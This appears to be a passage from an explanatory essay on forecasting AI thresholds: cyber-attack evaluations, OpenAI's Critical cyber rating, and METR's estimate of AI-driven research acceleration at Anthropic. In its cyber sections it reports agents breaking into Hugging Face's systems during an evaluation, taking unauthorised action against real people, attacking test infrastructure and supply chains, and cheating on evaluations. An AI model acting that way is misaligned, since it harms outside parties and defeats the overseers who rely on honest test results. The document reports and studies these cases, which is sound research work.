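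Steps can also succeed or fail together because they need the same skill. In the extreme case, this is true of all the steps within each milestone, and the model faces nine independent tests instead of 32. If it passes each test 90%, 95% or 98% of the time, it completes the whole run 39%, 63% or 83% of the time, which is a proportionally much smaller rise than with 32 independent steps.

Models can also retry failed steps. With two independent attempts at each step, a 90% success rate per step becomes 99%, and the chance of a complete run rises from 3% to 72%. Retrying uses tokens, which may help explain why AISI saw no complete run with a token budget below 30 million. However, Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models that do well on individual tasks often fail when they have to fix errors caused by their own earlier actions.

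In 2023, Schaeffer and co-authors took up the dispute over whether abrupt gains come from the model or the metric. In AISI's simulation, the metric seems to account for much of the abruptness. The average number of steps completed rose from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview and 28.5 for the best models of July, which is close to a straight line, while complete runs went from none to most. The metric can't explain everything, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also broke the trend on AISI's short tasks, where success doesn't require completing 32 steps in a row. The models probably did improve unusually fast that spring, and counting complete runs made the improvement look larger.

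A gain can be dangerous even if it is partly a result of the metric chosen. If the harm is data theft, the victim loses nothing from the database until the attack reaches it, so complete runs are a better guide to that harm than average progress through the attack, which is more useful for predicting when complete runs will start.

### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability by descriptions of what they can do, without any reference to task length. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Later models up to GPT-5.6 Sol also stayed at that level. The next level, Critical, applies if a model meets either of two conditions, set out in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026):

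- Without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. Companies had already taken this kind of precaution over biological weapons. On 1 September OpenAI said it believed that Astra met the definition of Critical.

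OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test in which models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In July, the most capable models that UK AISI and CAISI tested had achieved the most serious result, running their own code on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the flaws or their solutions in training, so it built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, during which it also found and used two zero-days. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

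Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a separate test, run with OpenAI's cooperation, in which models looked for flaws in real software and devices where none had been planted. Irregular grouped the challenges by how hard it expected them to be.

| Expected difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
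| All 226 challenges | 34 solved | 86 solved |

Astra was clearly the stronger model, but the difficulty labels are a poor scale. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones, so the labels below elite don't reliably rank challenges by how hard they are for AI. A forecaster who expected models to master the easy challenges first and then work upwards would have been wrong about both models.

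Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's definition unless "hardened" means less than "fully hardened". The expert tests OpenAI describes involved one browser and one operating system, and readers can reasonably disagree about whether that counts as "many" critical systems. OpenAI was right to apply the stronger safeguards, since a model that finds unknown flaws in a hardened browser could do a lot of damage. But anyone who had bet on when a Critical model would arrive would have had to rely on OpenAI's own interpretation of these words.

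Extrapolating a trend would not have given the date of the first Critical model either. Astra reached Critical about seven months after the first model reached High. At AISI's two doubling times, time horizons grow 1.8-fold or 2.8-fold in seven months. Nobody could have known in February that so little growth might separate the two levels, because neither level is defined by a length of task.

### From simulations to real systems

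The Last Ones is easier to attack than many real networks. Nobody defends it, the attacker isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and its designers made sure there was a way through. So AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

Incidents in 2026 showed that some of this skill carries over to real systems. In July, OpenAI's agents were taking a cyber evaluation when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The first case is good evidence that a model can break into a working company's systems. Neither case can be used to estimate a success rate, because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed unnoticed.

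In both cases the agents acted outside their instructions, so the number of such incidents also depends on how often models do this. Tests of Astra gave contrasting results. OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and set traps to see whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But AISI found in September that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the target relies on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two tests put models in different situations, so both results may be correct, but a forecaster can't use either as a general rate. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes some scores harder to interpret, as cheating did for METR.

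RAND researchers recommend tests with people actively defending the network. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that this realism is needed because AI has outgrown the simpler tests, though it costs more and makes the result depend on the defenders' skill. The test would then be a contest, like the chess games for which Elo ratings worked. CAISI already plots models on a scale with the same spacing as in chess, where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task, but its tasks have no active opponent. With human defenders, a model's success rate could fall from one year to the next because the defenders had improved, perhaps with the help of the same model. Forecasting when attacks become dangerous would therefore also require forecasting how good the defence will be.

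## The point at which AI doubles the speed of AI research

OpenAI had to interpret words like "many" and "hardened" before it could rate Astra as Critical. Anthropic has a threshold that contains a number. The company reaches it, roughly, when it makes two years' worth of AI progress in one year and AI is plausibly the reason.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's safety policy calls this threshold "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

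- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to AI research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic can reach the threshold based on a forecast, because its wording includes "or expects". The word "plausibly" makes the causal requirement easy to meet, but "overall" is harder to satisfy because nobody has a measure of overall capability.

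Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that if AI does a large share of the research, the next model arrives sooner and does even more of the work on its successor. Each round leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it helps to build another. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to be monitoring its internal AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal. Rodriguez takes the second goal to mean security that can stop the world's best-resourced hackers. Such security takes a long time to build, so Anthropic needs advance warning of the threshold.

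### The index behind the measurement

Anthropic tracks its progress with AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Lewis criticised. Anthropic can include its unreleased models in AECI. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, says Anthropic probably also uses a larger set of internal benchmarks.

To find the change of pace, an analyst plots the index scores of the company's models by date, fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the second slope by the first. The pseudonymous commenter dprkay estimates the recent trend at 29 points a year (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026). If that is 1.9 times the earlier pace, the index used to rise about 15 points a year, and a year of progress at the recent pace equals 1.9 years at the old one.

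Progress can look very different when judged from a single model. Todd noted that Claude Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in 2.2 months, or 2.7 times the normal pace, on the version of the index that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.7. He also wrote that outsiders thought the model was on trend on Epoch's index. One of his readers replied that both judgements were based on the same data from Anthropic.

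### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team from METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, at the company's invitation. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of its access at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 members of staff. Three of the unreleased models had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

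METR published its conclusions on 5 November:

- Since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
- Taking all its evidence together, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.
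- METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its tentative estimate was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.
- It found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It wasn't confident of this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

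The confidence interval covers the noise in the fit, but not the choice of analysis method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies.

Even if we accept the interval, it doesn't show that the pace has doubled. If we treat the interval as a probability distribution that is roughly lognormal above 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2.

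If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from the normal pace to 1.9 times that pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times normal (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That would fall short if the policy required AI to double the pace by itself. As Cotra summarizes it, though, the policy requires only that the doubling be plausibly attributable to AI, and an 80% share is easily enough for that.

METR listed reasons why the estimate of 1.9 could be too high or too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a fairer baseline were 20% faster, the estimate would fall to 1.6. However, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further. METR also noted that AI's scores on mathematics tests had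 not risen much faster even as AI was solving famous open problems, so the index may miss some of the progress that matters most.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. The published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

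Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and might show other companies how to go faster. The second reason is serious, because the threshold is meant to provide warning of a faster race. But the redactions prevent outsiders from reconstructing the 80%, the only figure that distinguishes a company whose AI is speeding up research from one that has simply been doing well.

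The public evidence that AI helped cause the acceleration is fairly thin. Rodriguez notes that the acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time. An Anthropic researcher told METR that the company had found very promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. METR also heard that most of the gain still came from AI assisting people, and that there were early signs of AI doing research by itself.

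### Whether Anthropic had already crossed the line

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how this report differed from a private version that METR saw. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

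A public statement of "about 2, and possibly more" would have been just as true and much more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

| Estimate | Published | Pace compared with the past |
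|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, public version | August 2026 | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version | November 2026 | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | About 1.7 |
| METR, index only | November 2026 | 1.9 |

(The system-card figures are as Mowshowitz reports them.)

The last three rows don't show that the pace rose from 1.5 to 1.9 within weeks. The 1.5 was a lower bound, and METR said its estimate was higher than the 1.7 because it included newer, unreleased models. The private August figure was already higher than all three.

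Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Days earlier, the company had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Her conclusion seems right if "overall capabilities progress" can mean progress on tasks with clear answers, since METR's best estimate is a factor of about 2 and the policy also counts expected progress. But METR didn't measure messier work, so a reader could still object that its estimate doesn't cover "overall" progress.

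McCandlish promised that Anthropic would report within weeks on where it stood. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic stated in a later filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold, judging by its current pace and by what it expected of its next models. It was still evaluating the implications. Anthropic both sets the threshold and decides when it has reached it, so a forecaster betting on the date would have had to predict the company's judgement as well as its progress. The private estimate was close to 2 by August, and the public admission came about three months later.

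### A jump, a late arrival or a faster pace

Rodriguez considers the philosopher Toby Ord's objection to METR's figure the strongest. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. With that jump accounted for, the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as before. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos did not fit the data on its own, but fit well if the slope also rose to 1.63 times its earlier value.

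The difference between a one-off jump and a lasting increase in the rate of progress matters for the threshold, because a company can't repeat the jump every year without much larger training runs. A forecaster who mistakes the jump for a faster rate will expect too much progress next year.

A second objection is that a speed-up may have some cause other than AI assistance. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the best score on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when companies started training models to reason. Most of that speed-up came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's progress didn't speed up in the same way until late 2025. So each company doubled its pace once. Nobody credited AI coding assistants for OpenAI's doubling, because the assistants weren't good enough in 2024. Nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's doubling shouldn't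 be the same speed-up arriving a year later.

Epoch AI's own tests support the first half of this argument. Epoch fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and reasoning models seemed to be the cause.

The lower figure of 1.4 that METR got with other companies' models also fits the explanation that Anthropic was catching up. METR's alternative explanation is that Anthropic's models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. METR agrees that causes other than AI mattered a lot in late 2025, but disagrees with nostalgebraist about how large their share still was a year later. The evidence for METR's answer is mostly redacted. According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris also defends METR by saying that the test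 scores were never the main reason for its conclusion. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on the result with public data and ended up convinced by it.

The two objections suggest that a factor of 2 is too high for the lasting part of the acceleration and that the 80% figure is too uncertain to use in a forecast, but neither shows that AI isn't helping.

### Why the pace depends on the scale

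METR's 1.9 is a ratio of two rates, so it depends on how the index spaces its scores. If a company's best model scores 100 one year, 110 the next and 130 the year after, the index rises 10 points and then 20, so the pace doubles. Subtracting 90 from each score and dividing by 10 gives 1, 2 and 4. Counted in doublings, the index then rises by one each year, so the pace is constant.

| Year | Index | Rise | Relabelled index, log₂((index − 90)/10) | Rise |
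|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | 0 | |
| 2 | 110 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 130 | 20 | 2 | 1 |

The relabelled index keeps the models in the same order, but the pace of progress is now constant. If the original index is only ordinal, both columns describe the models equally well, and "twice as fast" has no meaning. An interval scale allows only relabellings like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, which leave the ratio between the two rates of progress at 2.

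METR's time horizon shows the same effect with real data. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. That increase of about 7 hours is larger than all the progress from zero to Opus 4.5, but it is only 1.3 doublings. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch below 30 minutes, which is a reason to distrust measurement in doublings too.

However, a sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of scale than this example suggests. Suppose the index was rising 15 points a year just before a model scored 140 and 29 points a year just after. Any smooth relabelling of the scores multiplies both slopes by the same factor, because both apply at the same score, so their ratio stays at about 1.9. A relabelling could remove the change of pace only if its own slope changed abruptly at exactly 140, for instance because a new set of benchmarks came into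 use there.

An abrupt break in October 2025 would be the most convincing evidence of acceleration, but it would look more like the result of a new training method than of help from AI that grew with each model. A gradual bend would fit that growing help better, but relabelling the capability scale can straighten it. There are too few models to be sure which of the two the data show.

### Evidence for one scale over another

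Regnault's check on thermometers would work here too. If two indexes built from separate sets of benchmarks both gave a ratio near 1.9, we would have a reason to trust the intervals. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses is discouraging so far, though part of the spread is noise.

Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed a different scale for comparing the pace of AI companies. It published how its models' perplexity in pretraining has improved. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is about what comes next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Each halving of perplexity reduces uncertainty by one bit per prediction, so equal steps on a logarithmic scale represent equal improvements in prediction, provided that everyone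 uses the same text and divides it up in the same way. But somebody would still have to work out how better prediction relates to research or hacking. The measure would also miss gains from training after pretraining, which is how models learn to reason.

It may be better to compare speeds over the same stretch of the scale. If one company took two years to get from 110 to 130 and another took one year, the second was twice as fast, however the scale is relabelled. But Anthropic's threshold compares this year's progress with that of earlier years, when its models had much lower scores. No one observed how long the old methods would have needed to cover this year's stretch.

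A company could test whether AI doubles its research speed by giving two similar teams the same computing power and target score, letting only one use AI, and timing both. It would need an ordered scale and a clock, and it could also measure how much of the speed-up AI had caused. However, the team without AI would have to work for months at what the company believes is half speed. A smaller experiment, using one training method for a few weeks, would still provide better evidence than an opinion poll.

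### Staff who feel twelve times as productive

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had estimated about half that for Claude Mythos 5. METR called these estimates very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and because one person's productivity gain is different from the company's.

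AI can speed up part of the work much more than it speeds up research as a whole. Suppose AI makes someone 12 times as fast at half of their work and doesn't help with the rest. A job of 100 hours now takes 50 + 50/12, or about 54 hours, so the person is only 1.8 times as fast overall. Research also depends on experiments that run on a limited number of chips, and writing the code faster doesn't make those experiments run faster. The two estimates could both be right. If the pace of progress grew with the fourth root of staff productivity, a 12-fold gain in productivity would make progress 1.86 times as fast.

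METR has long distrusted such estimates, and has rejected them as evidence both for alarm and for calm. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, AI users estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later, and they expected 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. The same month, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for using a staff survey to argue that the risk was very low. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

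Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for basic facts about an earlier poll, such as what the question was and how long people spent answering it. Without these, a reader can't tell whether "four times as productive" refers to speed, the amount of work or a general feeling.

Counting code avoids relying on opinions but has other problems. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) put this into several standard economic models and found that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, if a line of code is worth as much as before. He stresses that some of his colleagues at METR disagree. Treating each line as equally valuable is a large assumption, since AI systems can easily write long code. Even a true doubling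 of researchers' output would less than double the company's rate of progress if a lack of computing power holds researchers back.

### When faster research speeds itself up

A company can double its pace of research once and then stay at that pace. Progress would keep accelerating only under a further condition, which economists' growth models express with a number called r. This number is how many times software efficiency (the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing) doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

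Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easy discoveries are gone, so the next doubling of efficiency takes more work, by a factor of 2^(1/r). The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is therefore

2^(1/r) / 2.

If r is 1, the work and the workforce both double and the pace stays the same. If r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, progress slows even though machines do all the research. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

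| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 19.7 months | 59 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.5 | 4.8 months | 2.4 months | 20 months |

When r is 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about 29 months. That can't happen, so some limit missing from the formula must stop the process.

Experiments are the most likely limit. AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a larger workforce adds less while it waits for results. Suppose doubling the workforce raises research effort by only 41% (a factor of √2). With r at 1.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.59 times as much work as the last, and therefore 12% longer. More efficient software also lets many experiments run on fewer chips, which loosens the limit. METR looked for such bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw no sign of serious ones in the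 following 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis.

The threshold r = 1 follows from the theory, as k = 1 does for a nuclear reactor. Fermi could measure every morning how close his reactor was to k = 1, but r has to be estimated from the history of a field in which everything grew at once. If software efficiency doubled every 8 months while cumulative effort doubled every 10, r would be 10/8, or 1.25. But if the measure of efficiency overstated the pace by 50%, efficiency really doubled every 12 months and r is 0.83, which changes the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

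METR had expected diminishing returns of this kind to make a large acceleration unlikely, and it was worried partly because none were visible at Anthropic. But r can't be inferred from the 1.9 figure. People still direct the research at Anthropic, and McCandlish notes METR's conclusion that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model. AI assistance can double the pace of research in a field where r is 0.7, but progress would then slow again unless the assistance kept improving.

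### Forecasts of what comes next

Many forecasters had expected less than METR found. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team didn't expect a substantial speed-up, and one well-informed forecaster had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR would not be surprised by 1.3, so the upper end of that forecast isn't clearly wrong.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* places a similar speed-up of research in early 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. Rodriguez and Mowshowitz both conclude that events are a few months ahead of the scenario. But this is one milestone, and Naam finds progress far behind the scenario on another, the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

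Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Rodriguez describes how that might go, with two years' worth of progress taking one year, then the same amount taking six months, three months and six weeks. These four steps add up to less than two years, assuming the pace doubles after each one. If the pace rose by 40% each time instead, they would take 31 months, though each step would still be shorter than the one before. A forecaster can't tell which pattern will follow from one observed doubling, whose size is uncertain and which is partly due to other causes.

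Another extrapolation starts from the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Todd, as quoted by Mowshowitz, expects Claude to lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and perhaps to do nearly all of it by the end of that year. A straight line through the two percentages, taking the first as 1%, reaches 90% in about November 2027. A straight line through their log-odds reaches 90% in early 2027, although in the example with three test scores the log-odds gave the later date. The remaining tasks may be the hardest. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could become at most ten times as fast, however quickly Claude did the rest.

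Shlegeris now puts the chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. There is no scale for measuring superintelligence and no agreed way to decide whether the forecast came true, so an uneventful year would be some evidence against it but wouldn't settle how good a judgement it was.

The dispute about compounding is easier to test. Anthropic's index will rise about 15 points in the next six months if the pace stays at 29 points a year, and about 23 if the pace climbs to three times the old rate. Two checkpoints that dprkay thinks come from the same pretrained model differ by less than 2 points, so the 8-point difference between these forecasts should be visible by the spring of 2027, if Anthropic publishes the scores of its internal models and keeps the same tests.
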